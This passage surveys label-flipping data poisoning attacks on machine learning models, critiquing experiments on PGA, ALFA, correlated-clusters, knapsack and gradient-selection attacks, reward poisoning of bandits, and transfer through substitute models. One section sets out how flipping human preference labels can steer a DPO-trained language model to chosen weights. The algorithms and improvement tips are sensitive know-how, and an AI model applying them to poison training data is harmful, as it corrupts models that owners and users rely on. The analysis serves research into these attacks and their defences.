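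They then attacked click data from Yahoo's front page, where each reward must be 0 or 1. Like PGA, their method relaxes the rewards to values between 0 and 1 and rounds afterwards. It tries 10,000 thresholds, setting rewards above the threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and keeps the successful threshold with the fewest flips. The best thresholds for three kinds of visitor were 0.045, 0.191 and 0.044, so even a reward raised only slightly above zero could become a false click. The relaxed solution is far from whole flips because the attacker minimises a sum of squares, which favours many small changes, whereas maximising a convex loss favours a few large ones. The thresholds are not strictly necessary, since each flip shifts an article's predicted reward by a fixed amount, and sorting the flips by that amount would find the fewest that raise the prediction to a given level.

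The three attacks flipped 82, 9 and 19 of 8,000 rewards, about 1 per cent at most. Ma and colleagues consider this a small effort, but clicks were rare. Their effort ratios imply that the data contained only about 250 clicks for 20 articles, or roughly 13 per article. Each attack put all its false clicks on the target article. Anyone who counted clicks by article would notice 82 extra clicks on one article, but might not notice 9. The attack with 9 flips also had the smallest side effects, changing the recommended article for 7.5 per cent of test visitors, compared with 54 per cent for the attack with 82 flips and 50 per cent for the attack with 19.

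Ma and colleagues also worked out when the attack is impossible. If the target visitor's features are orthogonal to those of every earlier visitor who saw the target article or some rival article, no change in the rewards can affect either prediction. The attack then fails if the rival's bonus plus the required margin exceeds the target's bonus. Collecting more data usually removes such cases, so it can expose more visitors to attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) extended attacks on rewards to algorithms that ignore the visitor's features. It covers both attackers who alter stored rewards between updates and those who change each reward as it arrives.

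Other attacks on regression that change only the responses seem to be rare. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), presented as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, considers an attacker who adds new points to the training set. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes two more recent studies in which the attacker also adds points, by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) on ridge regression and by Suvak and colleagues (2026) on linear regression. Both studies concentrate on choosing the features of the added points.

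One reason may be that features are mathematically harder to attack than responses. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) sought to change one chosen coefficient, as Mei and Zhu did, by adding a point or modifying existing ones. They found a closed formula for the best added point, but needed a semidefinite relaxation when the attacker also wants the other coefficients to change as little as possible. An attacker who controls the responses can set the chosen coefficient to zero and leave the others unchanged by subtracting β₁xᵢ₁ from each response i, where β₁ is the original fitted coefficient and xᵢ₁ is the value of its feature in record i. This is the smallest change that achieves both goals, measured by the sum of squares.

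The least-squares coefficients are a linear function of changes to the responses only when the responses are separate from the inputs. Russo's *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* examines attacks on the least-squares estimates that engineers use to design controllers from recorded data. In such data, the state of a system at one moment is both the response to the previous state and the input that predicts the next. An attacker who alters a response therefore also alters a row of the input matrix X, and the fitted coefficients are no longer linear in the changes.

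## Measured damage and transfer to unknown models

Zhao and colleagues tested PGA on 100 artificial points and on five public data sets. The public data sets were all fairly small, and most were already old in 2017.

| Data set | What the classifier has to tell apart | Points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Accepted and refused credit-card applications | 690 | 14 |
| W8a | Web pages inside and outside one category | 10,000 | 300 |
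| Spambase | Spam and legitimate e-mail | 4,601 | 57 |
| Wine | Two kinds of wine | 130 | 14 |
| Skin | Pixels that show skin and pixels that do not | 5,000 | 3 |

They used the LIBSVM and LIBLINEAR libraries for training and reported the best of 50 runs for each PGA attack. They measured the damage as the contaminated model's accuracy on its own training inputs, without a separate test set. This accuracy must refer to the original labels, because it falls as the attacks get stronger. (Their formal definition of success counts agreement with the reversed labels, which would rise.)

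### Twenty flips in the plane

Zhao and colleagues ran an integrity attack on the artificial points, which lie in a plane. They drew an arbitrary line as the target, and the attacker wants the victim to classify everything to the left of it as red and everything to the right as blue. The victims were the three linear classifiers, an SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 and an SVM with an RBF kernel (γ = 0.1), all with C = 1. With 20 label flips, all five decision boundaries moved very close to the target. The paper shows this in plots but gives no number for how close they came.

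The attacker flipped mostly the same points whichever model was the victim, and Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks transfer. This evidence is weak because all five attacks had the same target. The most useful labels to flip are those that disagree with the target, and these are the same points for every victim.

The plots also show the only test of an integrity attack. All the experiments on real data test availability attacks, so they don't show how well PGA would work for a spammer who wants particular messages delivered.

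### Damage to an SVM the attacker knows

Zhao and colleagues compared PGA with two other attacks, in a setting where the attacker knows that the victim is an SVM and tries to lower its accuracy. One flips labels at random and keeps the most damaging of 50 attempts, and the other is ALFA. PGA did more damage than either, and Zhao and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test. PGA had 50 attempts, while ALFA had only one because its starting point is fixed. The comparison also left out the attacks of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, one of which maximises the same tilt as PGA, so it does not show whether the gradient search is better than simpler ways of maximising that tilt.

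They single out the result on W8a, where flipping 30 per cent of the labels cut the SVM's accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent. The starting accuracy is surprisingly low for such an unbalanced data set. Only 3 per cent of W8a's points belong to the positive class, according to *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), and *Imbalanced dataset for benchmarking* (2016) gives a ratio of 33 to 1 for W7a, a companion set of web pages. A classifier that always chose the larger class would be right about 97 per cent of the time, more often than the clean SVM was.

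An SVM with a bias and C = 1 could not do so badly on a representative sample. Among 10,000 points, about 300 would belong to the rare class. A classifier that always outputs −1 has a hinge loss of 2 on each of these and 0 on the rest, for a total of about 600, and its penalty is ½. Training minimises the objective, so the trained SVM's total loss is at most about 600.5. Each misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the SVM makes at most about 600 errors and its accuracy is at least about 94 per cent.

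Zhao and colleagues used only part of W8a, whose training file alone has 49,749 points, and do not say how they chose it. They may have included a larger share of the rare class, or their SVM may have had no bias term, since LIBLINEAR omits it by default.

The damage is large. Even if the sample contained every rare point in W8a, a model that always gave the same answer could score roughly 80 per cent, far above the attacked model's 30. But damage this large would be easy to notice. The attack changed 30 per cent of the labels, so a model that matches 30 per cent of the original labels can match at most 60 per cent of the contaminated ones. An owner who expected accuracy of 90 per cent or more would see that the model did not fit even its training data.

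### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker who does not know the victim's learning algorithm can pick a substitute model, build the target weights for it, run PGA and put the resulting labels into the training set. The victim then trains on these labels with its own algorithm. The attacker needs the real training inputs and labels, but not access to the victim's predictions.

Zhao and colleagues define a good substitute as one whose attacks work against a broad range of victims. They tried the same five models as in the plane, each as substitute and as victim, and added three victims trained with MATLAB's default settings:

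- a decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests on single features;
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the majority label among the k closest training points;
- naive Bayes, which models each feature separately within each class.

The attacker could flip 30 per cent of the labels, or 1,380 of the 4,601 in the Spambase data set. The next table gives the victims' accuracy on Spambase. Each column is one attack, named after its substitute model, and lower accuracy means more damage.

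| Victim | Attack from SVM | Attack from logistic | Attack from LS-SVM | Attack from polynomial SVM | Attack from RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Logistic | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| LS-SVM | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| RBF SVM | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Tree | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
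| Nearest neighbours | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The table has no column for clean labels or random flips, so it doesn't show how much each attack lowered accuracy. The class balance gives a rough baseline. *Scalable Nonlinear AUC Maximization Methods* (2017) reports a class ratio of 1.53 for Spambase, so a filter that labelled every message legitimate would have an accuracy of 0.60. Attacks from linear models pushed all three linear victims below that baseline and naive Bayes to about 0.35.

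### Two victims that memorise their labels

The nearest-neighbour accuracy hardly changes from one attack to the next, for a reason unrelated to transfer. MATLAB uses a single neighbour by default, and on the training set each point is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier returns the label it was given. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, it scores 0.70 whichever labels the attacker chose. On Australian, all five attacks give exactly 0.70. The few deviations on the other data sets, up to 0.75 on Skin, may come from duplicate inputs with conflicting labels.

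The decision tree behaves similarly. MATLAB grows deep trees by default, and a deep tree reproduces most of its training labels. Its accuracy stays near 0.70 on all three data sets, ranging from 0.62 to 0.76. The scores of these two victim models therefore mostly reflect the size of the budget. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that on Spambase the attacks from linear models transfer significantly better to the tree, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. For the tree and nearest neighbours, the numbers differ by at most 0.03, so only the naive Bayes results support the conclusion.

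For linear victims, the lack of a test set matters much less. When the training points greatly outnumber the weights, training accuracy is close to accuracy on new data from the same source. This holds for all weight vectors at once, including one that an attacker has steered. Skin has 5,000 points for 4 weights and Spambase has 4,601 points for 58 weights, so the damage to linear classifiers on these datasets should carry over to new inputs. The argument is weaker for Australian, which has 690 points for 15 weights, and it does not cover models that can memorise their data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring error on separate test points.

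### Are linear models better substitutes?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks computed on linear models transfer better than attacks computed on kernel SVMs. The following table, which leaves out the tree and nearest neighbours, can be used to check this. For each attack, "own" is the accuracy of the model on which the attacker computed it, and "others" is the average accuracy of the remaining five victims. The attack transfers successfully if "others" is low.

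| Attack computed on | Australian: own | Australian: others | Spambase: own | Spambase: others | Skin: own | Skin: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Logistic | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| LS-SVM | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| RBF SVM | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

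The averages agree with the conclusion on all three data sets. They are somewhat biased against kernel SVMs as substitutes, because two of the five victims of an attack from a linear model are other linear models. But the result also holds when only kernel SVMs are counted as victims. On every data set, a linear SVM is a better substitute than a polynomial SVM for attacking an RBF model, and a better substitute than an RBF SVM for attacking a polynomial model.

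The RBF model is a poor substitute even though the attack on it works. On Skin, the attack lowers the RBF model's accuracy to 0.38 but leaves a linear SVM at 0.94. Although 30 per cent of its training labels were false, the SVM was wrong on only 6 per cent of the points, so its predictions differed from at least 24 per cent of those labels, much as they might if the mistakes were random. The attack computed on the linear SVM lowers the RBF model's accuracy to 0.58. *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* reports that the positive class makes up 21 per cent of the full Skin set, so a constant answer would score 0.79 if the 5,000 pixels are representative.

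The polynomial SVM on Spambase differs because the attack computed against it was weak even before transfer. That attack leaves the polynomial model at 0.76 and the other victims at 0.71 on average, so it does no less damage after transfer. Flips computed against each of the three linear substitutes did far more harm to the polynomial model, taking it to 0.62 or 0.63. When PGA attacked the polynomial model directly, it therefore failed to find at least three much more damaging sets of flips within the budget.

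PGA also missed more damaging attacks in other cases. The attacker computed the attack on the victim's own type of model in 15 cases, one for each of the five models on each data set. In seven of them, an attack computed on another type of model did more damage. The difference was only 0.01 or 0.02 in three of the seven, but even a linear SVM could be affected. On Skin, PGA lowered the linear SVM's score to 0.56 when the attack was computed on a linear SVM and to 0.46 when it was computed on an LS-SVM.

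The objective may be part of the explanation, since a larger tilt does not necessarily cause more errors, especially among the 1,711 features of a degree-2 polynomial on Spambase. The approximate gradient or unlucky starting points could also be responsible. Zhao and colleagues do not report the cosines their attacks reached, which would help to separate these causes. An attacker who knows the victim can avoid most of the loss by running PGA on several models, training the victim on each resulting set of labels and keeping the labels that cause the most errors.

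An attacker who does not know the victim cannot make that comparison, and the choice among linear substitutes matters. Logistic regression narrowly gave the lowest average on Australian, the SVM gave the lowest on Spambase, and the LS-SVM gave the lowest on Skin. The choice also matters when the victim is linear, although Zhao and colleagues call those results comparable. On Australian, the LS-SVM fell to 0.25 under its own attack but only to 0.42 and 0.48 under the attacks from the other two linear models.

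All of these results are for a budget of 30 per cent. The experiments do not test transfer at the 1 or 5 per cent that an attacker with a modest number of accounts might control. They also do not use a neural network as either the substitute or the victim.

### Why poisoning transfers

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation that is also relevant to label flips, although their attacker adds malicious points to the training set. Their attacker has neither the victim's learning algorithm nor its training data and must collect similar data to train the substitute, whereas Zhao and colleagues hide only the algorithm.

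The explanation starts from a small change to a poisoning point. Let r be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to that point, and r̂ the same gradient for the substitute. An attacker who knows the victim moves the point along r, and one who has only the substitute moves it along r̂. For small changes of a given length, the damage done through the substitute, as a share of the damage possible with full knowledge, is

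r̂ᵀr / (‖r̂‖ ‖r‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attack transfers well when the same changes would harm both models. The length of r matters too, because it limits how much damage any attack can do. Weakly regularised victims tend to have longer gradients, and Demontis and colleagues found them easier to poison than strongly regularised victims of the same type.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using 500 images for training, 1,000 for computing the attack and a separate 1,000 for measuring the error. Poisoning points made up as much as 20 per cent of the training set, and the results are averages over ten random splits. The cosine correlated with how well the attacks transferred. The best substitutes were usually regularised about as strongly as the victim, though strongly regularised logistic and ridge models did better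 than this rule predicts against linear victims. On a smaller set of face photographs, they found no clear difference between strongly and weakly regularised substitutes.

The same value of C can let an RBF model fit its labels much more closely than a linear one. Some of the difference between linear and kernel substitutes that Zhao and colleagues attribute to linearity on Australian, Spambase and Skin could therefore come from regularisation. They report their settings only for the artificial points. A fair test would vary the penalty and the kernel separately.

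In the experiments, attacks computed on a substitute model sometimes did more damage than direct attacks, which would be impossible if the cosine formula were exact. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother substitute can lead the search to a better optimum than the victim's own loss does. This may have happened with the polynomial SVM on Spambase, where the linear models may have given PGA an easier problem and so led it to better label flips.

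The formula has a simple counterpart for labels. If the attacker flips the labels whose flips most damage the substitute, the harm to the victim is, to a first approximation, the sum of those flips' individual effects on it. Transfer then depends on how much the most damaging flips for the two models overlap. The overlap is likely to be large for linear classifiers trained on the same inputs, since each flip pushes the weights along the flipped point's input vector. In an RBF model, a flip mainly affects predictions near the flipped point, so flips that cause errors in several separate regions could largely cancel out in a linear model. This would explain why the SVM stayed at 0.94 on Skin, but nobody seems to have checked which pixels the attack relabelled.

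Demontis and colleagues also attacked random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, using simpler models as substitutes. The forests held up well, as did the networks when the substitute was a strongly regularised linear model. The suggested reason is that such flexible models can fit a few strange images without changing their other predictions. That protection may be weaker against label flips, because a flipped label is attached to a genuine input, and similar inputs will appear after training, whereas a distorted digit is unlike the genuine ones.

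Research on transfer has drawn little on PGA. Demontis and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper. They say the only earlier work on the transfer of availability poisoning was by Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, whose preliminary tests indicated that poisoning points transfer among logistic regression and two simple kinds of neural network.

Papers that cite PGA mostly repeat the original paper's claims. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as effective against black-box linear models. *BadLabel* (2023), which extends label flipping to deep networks and to tasks with more than two classes, groups it with attacks on simple linear models and overlooks the kernel SVMs. Neither reports a new test, and nobody seems to have published an independent repetition of the original experiments. Anyone who tried to repeat them would have to guess which points were chosen from W8a, as well as the missing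 details of the algorithm.

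## Comparison with other poisoning attacks

PGA is one of several ways to choose which labels to flip. In seven of the 15 tests on a known victim, it failed to find a more damaging set of labels that was within the budget, so the other methods' search strategies matter. Some attackers avoid this search by changing something other than labels.

### Alternating between labels and weights

ALFA, the attack that Zhao and colleagues used as their main baseline, works by repeated correction. The attacker trains an SVM on the original labels and records two hinge losses for each point, ξᵢ⁰ for the original label and ξᵢ¹ for the flipped one. The attacker then looks for a flip vector q and new weights w, whose losses are εᵢ⁰ and εᵢ¹, that minimise

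½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + qᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)]

The attacker's objective is small when the new classifier fits the contaminated labels well and the clean classifier fits them badly. The attacker minimises it by alternating between training an SVM on the weighted labels with the weights q fixed, which is a quadratic program, and solving a linear program for q with the classifier w fixed.

Let m be a point's margin, measured with its original label. Flipping that label changes the point's loss by s(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m). If every flip uses the same share of the attacker's budget, the attacker solves the linear program by flipping the B points for which s(m) falls most from the clean classifier to the new one. These are the points that the clean classifier confidently gets right and the new one gets wrong.

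ALFA sets all the new losses to zero in the first round, so it flips the points with the largest clean margins. This is the furthest-first rule, which ALFA then improves on by retraining. In the four-point example with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, the first round flips both outer points, and w becomes −1/3. In the second round the outer points score 6 and the inner points 8/3, so the flips stay the same and the search stops. PGA flips the same two points only if its random start is favourable.

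No step can increase ALFA's objective, but the search may end with a poor set of flips. The objective also measures how well a new classifier fits the false labels, which is only indirectly related to the number of errors on the true labels.

### Gradients, random tilts and clusters

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added three other search methods, each with a different answer to the problem that flips work in combination.

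The alfa-cr attacker uses the hinge loss on the true labels as the objective and climbs its gradient, which includes the response of the dual variables. Starting from the original labels, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Move every label a small distance along the gradient and clip it to an allowed range.
2. Retrain the SVM on the fractional labels and store them if they are the best so far.
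3. At regular intervals, rank the points by how far their labels have moved in the stored solution, go back to the original labels and flip the top p, where p grows by one each time.

The attack ends when p reaches the budget. The gradient steps don't limit the total change, so the stored solution may rely on small changes to far more labels than the attacker can flip. Returning to hard labels at intervals keeps the search from drifting too far from labels a victim could receive. The attacker ranks the points again each time, so a better flip can later replace an early one.

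For alfa-tilt, the attacker draws a random SVM and gives every point the score

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ

Here sᵢ is the point's margin under the clean SVM and qᵢ is its margin under the random one, each divided by its largest value. The attacker flips the B points with the lowest scores and, after many random draws, keeps the set that turns the hyperplane furthest. The suggested value of both β₁ and β₂ is 0.1, while αᵢ/C runs from 0 to 1, so the attacker almost always flips reserve vectors before error vectors. The random SVM coordinates the flips by favouring points whose labels match their side of one random hyperplane. Flipping these points pushes the trained classifier away from that hyperplane.

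The correlated-clusters attacker grows sets of label flips, starting with a small population of single flips chosen at random. For each set in the population, the attacker tries a random selection of one-label changes, retrains after each and counts the errors on the original labels. It then adds the set produced by the best change to the population and removes the worst set. If a set exceeds the budget, the attacker undoes the flip whose reversal reduces the errors least.

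Growing clusters takes about B training runs for each new set, and the attacker must create at least B sets. With 500 points and B = 100 flips, that is at least 10,000 runs, compared with 45,050 for the greedy attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

### How the four searches performed

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared the four attacks with three simple rules: flip the furthest points, flip the nearest points, or flip at random and keep the best of ten attempts. They began with two artificial data sets in the plane, one separable by a line and the other by a parabola. Each had 200 training points, of which the attacker could flip 20, and 800 test points.

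Flipping 10 per cent of the labels raised the test error of an SVM with an RBF kernel on the parabolic data from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. The correlated clusters attack did the most damage both here and against a linear SVM on the linearly separable data. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did better than ALFA on the linearly separable data but not on the parabolic data.

The result for the RBF kernel goes against earlier theoretical work, which recommended bounded kernels. The similarity values of these kernels cannot exceed a fixed limit, which restricts how much one training point can affect the model, however extreme its features. That protection doesn't help when the attacker changes only the labels. A flexible kernel may even make the model more vulnerable, since well-chosen label flips can distort a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

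The second experiment used five public data sets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), with 500 training and 500 test samples from each. Cross-validation set C and the kernel width. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the four designed attacks raised the error to nearly 50 per cent, while the simple rules hardly reached 30 per cent. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall and brought the RBF model's error to almost 50 per cent on dna and seismic. On acoustic and ijcnn1, ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as much damage with far less computation.

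ALFA was not consistently the strongest of the four attacks, so PGA's advantage over it does not show that PGA would beat correlated clusters. No published experiment seems to compare the two directly. The error rates of nearly 50 per cent depend on small training sets and an attacker with perfect knowledge.

Furthest-first flipping did rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF models, where a flip mostly affects nearby predictions.

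### Scoring flips without retraining

All these searches, like PGA, retrain the victim many times. Mei and Zhu avoid this by scoring each flip against a target model h* that never changes. The gain from flipping label i is the amount by which the flip reduces the target's loss:

gᵢ = ℓ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)) − ℓ(−yᵢ, h*(xᵢ))

If cᵢ is the cost of the flip and L the total budget, the attacker solves

maximise Σᵢ gᵢzᵢ subject to Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ L, with zᵢ = 0 or 1

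This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. It is NP-hard, and Mei and Zhu approximate it with a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the flip with the highest gain per unit of budget used. They cite a guarantee that the total gain is at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39 per cent, of the best possible.

The greedy rule as printed doesn't always achieve the guarantee. Suppose the budget is 10, one flip has a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a gain of 10 and a cost of 10. The attacker takes the first because its ratio of gain to cost is higher. The second then no longer fits within the budget, so the attacker ends up with 20 per cent of the best gain. The guarantee holds if the attacker also compares the greedy result with the best single flip and keeps the better. When every flip's cost is small relative to the budget, as in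 Mei and Zhu's experiment, the greedy rule is nearly optimal without this comparison.

However, the guarantee covers only the gain, not the effect on the trained model. In an availability attack on an SVM, where the target is the clean model with its sign reversed, the gain gᵢ equals ALFA's first-round score. With equal costs, the knapsack attack is therefore ALFA stopped before its first correction, so it should be weak against RBF models, as furthest-first flipping is.

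Mei and Zhu tested the method on the tumour records described earlier, with logistic regression and an SVM as the victim models. The total gain rose much faster than with random flips, or with random flips restricted to those with a positive gain. This is expected, because the greedy rule maximises total gain and neither baseline does.

### A smaller search and a second test of PGA

*Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021) shortens ALFA's search by leaving out much of the training set. The attacker first fits a boosted ensemble of decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each point's prediction. A small gradient means that the ensemble already fits the point well. The attacker keeps the points with the smallest gradients and a random sample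 of the rest, which in one experiment made up 49 and 1 per cent of the data respectively.

The attacker then flips labels only among these candidates. The simplest version, GDS, flips labels at random, retrains and keeps the attempt that causes the most errors on validation data. OGDS alternates between retraining and solving a linear program, much as ALFA does. sGDS replaces the linear program with sorting, which gives the same flips when every flip counts equally towards the attacker's limit. Despite its name, the attack uses gradients only to select the candidates and does not perform gradient ascent.

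Vasu and colleagues compared sGDS with PGA on logistic regression, using four of Zhao and colleagues' data sets plus a set of banknote measurements and Ember, a collection of malicious and harmless programs. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Data set | Clean | PGA, 10% flips | sGDS, 10% flips | PGA, 20% flips | sGDS, 20% flips | PGA, 30% flips | sGDS, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
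| Spambase | 6.8 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 45.5 |
| Wine | 1.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 50.3 |
| Skin | 8.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 | 22.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Banknote | 1.9 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 32.0 | 53.5 |
| Ember | 41.1 | 47.1 | 52.1 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| Australian | 12.2 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 33.9 | 30.6 | 54.5 |

sGDS did more damage in 16 of the 18 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. (The accompanying text credits PGA with the better result on Spambase and offers an explanation, but the numbers show the opposite.)

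This is the closest thing to an independent test of PGA, and it suggests that the version Vasu and colleagues ran was weaker than the original. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, Zhao and colleagues' figures for logistic regression correspond to errors of 47 per cent on Australian, 52 on Spambase and 41 on Skin. Vasu and colleagues report 31, 38 and 39 for PGA. Compared with the original figures, sGDS still does more damage on Australian and slightly more on Skin, but less on Spambase. The comparison is rough, since Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the training points. Twice in the table, PGA also did less damage with 20 per cent of the labels flipped than with 10. An attacker can always flip fewer labels than the limit allows, so the search must have failed in those cases. Vasu and colleagues do not report how many random starts they gave PGA.

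PGA took 193 seconds per iteration and sGDS took 21, plus 14 seconds at the start. The paper reporting these times attributes the difference partly to PGA's use of the dual training problem and partly to matrix multiplication in the gradient computation. Neither is necessary, because an attacker can train logistic regression directly, calculate the dual variables from the margins and compute the gradient in one pass over the data.

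They also tested whether attacks computed on one model transfer to another. On Ember, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, an attack computed on logistic regression raised the error of LightGBM, a boosted-tree classifier, from 2.2 to 29 per cent. PGA raised it to 7.8 per cent and an attack computed on LightGBM itself to only 5.3, so a simple substitute was again more effective for computing the attack than the victim's own model. The LightGBM results on Australian and Banknote are less informative. Its error lies between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent under all five attacks, each of which flipped 30 per cent of the labels. The same error would be expected from a model that memorises the flipped labels and is tested on the same examples with their original labels, like the decision tree in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

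### Flipped preferences

The same problem has returned in training language models on people's choices between two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without first building a separate model of what people like.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simplified version in which a fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of features. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of these features. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, and let oᵢ be +1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. If u is the difference between the new model's weights and those of the reference model from which training starts, the DPO objective reduces to

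Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−oᵢβdᵢᵀu)) + (λ/2)‖u‖²

The constant β sets the scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is logistic regression on inputs βdᵢ with C = 1/λ, so it belongs to the family that Zhao and colleagues attacked, and PGA would apply to it unchanged.

Yang and colleagues take a different route. They show that flipping comparison i changes the gradient of the objective by oᵢβdᵢ, whatever the current weights are. The attacker chooses target weights θ† and computes the gradient g† of the clean objective at that point. Training on the flipped data will produce θ† exactly if the flips cancel this gradient:

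minimise Σᵢ zᵢ subject to Σᵢ zᵢoᵢβdᵢ = −g†, with zᵢ = 0 or 1

The attacker now has a list of fixed vectors and needs the smallest subset that adds up to a given total, with no nested training problem to solve.

The four-point example shows how this works for logistic regression with C = 1 and no bias. Flipping an inner point's label adds 1 to the gradient, and flipping an outer point's label adds 3. If the attacker wants w = −0.36, the clean gradient there is about −6.0, so the flips must add 6, which is possible only by flipping both outer points. If the attacker wants w = −0.92, the exact reverse of the clean model, the clean gradient is −8 and all four labels must be flipped.

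The formulation also shows that, for logistic regression, Mei and Zhu's gain gᵢ = −yᵢw*ᵀxᵢ measures a flip's effect on the gradient only along the target weights. An attacker who maximises the total gain pushes as hard as possible in that direction and ignores the others. Yang and colleagues' attacker has to match every component of the gradient, and stops once they match.

With many features and all-or-nothing flips, an exact match will rarely exist, so the attacker accepts a remainder of length ε. The trained weights then lie within ε/m of the target, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the objective and is at least λ. A lightly penalised model can therefore end up far from the target even when the remainder is small. Choosing the subset is still NP-hard in general, and Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods:

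- The lattice attack (BAL-A) allows whole-number multiples of each vector, penalises large multiples and uses a standard reduction algorithm to look for a combination close to the target sum. It aims for the fewest flips, but its cost rises steeply with the number of comparisons.
- The greedy attack (BMP-A) repeatedly picks the vector best aligned with what remains of the target sum and subtracts it, until the budget runs out or the remainder is small enough.

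The greedy rule as printed ranks vectors by the absolute value of their alignment, so it could pick one with negative alignment, which would make the remainder longer. An attacker would do better to consider only positive alignments.

The lattice and greedy attacks were both tested on Stanford Human Preferences, a public collection of comparisons. In one test on 50 comparisons, the target sum was computed from seven secretly chosen flips. Both attacks recovered exactly those seven, the lattice attack in 0.69 seconds and the greedy attack in about 0.00014 seconds. The greedy attack also ran on 401 comparisons with ten flips to find, and it worked better when the comparisons' vectors pointed in clearly different directions.

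The experiment shows that the methods can recover a solution known to exist. An attacker with their own target, such as a model that recommends a certain product, cannot be sure that a solution exists, and Yang and colleagues did not test such a target. They also assume that the attacker knows the feature function. If training changes the whole network, the effect of a flip depends on the current weights, so the attacker no longer has the fixed list of vectors.

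Yang and colleagues also show that the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips, because the feature vectors have length at most 1 and each flip therefore changes the gradient by at most 2β. The gradient g† is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target its length usually grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and so does the minimum number of flips. They cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues (2025) for attackers who add new comparisons.

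### Altering or adding inputs

An attacker who can change features has more freedom than one who can only change labels. In a linear classifier without a bias, a training point affects the loss only through the product of its label and its feature vector, so reversing the sign of every feature has the same effect as flipping the label. A feature attacker can also move the point in any other direction and by any distance.

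Mei and Zhu used this freedom in their wine experiment. If the dual variables stay fixed, moving input xᵢ by δᵢ changes w by αᵢyᵢδᵢ. To change w by Δ with the smallest sum of squared movements, the attacker moves each support vector by αᵢyᵢΔ/Σⱼαⱼ². With 100 error vectors and C = 1, each point moves by a hundredth of the length of Δ. The attack is then hard to see in any single record, but the attacker needs write access to all of them. The estimate is optimistic because the dual variables change when the inputs move.

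Adding points requires less access than changing labels. In the SpamBayes attack, the attacker only had to send mail, and the filter's owner supplied the labels. The effect of each added point depends mainly on whether its features are bounded. The following table uses the four-point SVM again, with C = 1 and no bias. In every row, the trained SVM misclassifies all four original points.

| Change to the training data | Points affected | Trained w |
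|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of −3 and 3 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Move the point at 3 to −6 and keep its label | 1 | −1/6 |
| Add a point at 9 with label −1 | 1 | −1/9 |
| Add three points at 3 with label −1 | 3 | −1/3 |

A single altered or added point can match two label flips if it is allowed to lie well outside the range of the original data, but a simple range check would find it. If added points must stay within that range, the attacker needs three to match two flips. Fewer flips are needed because each one removes a correct label as well as adding a false one.

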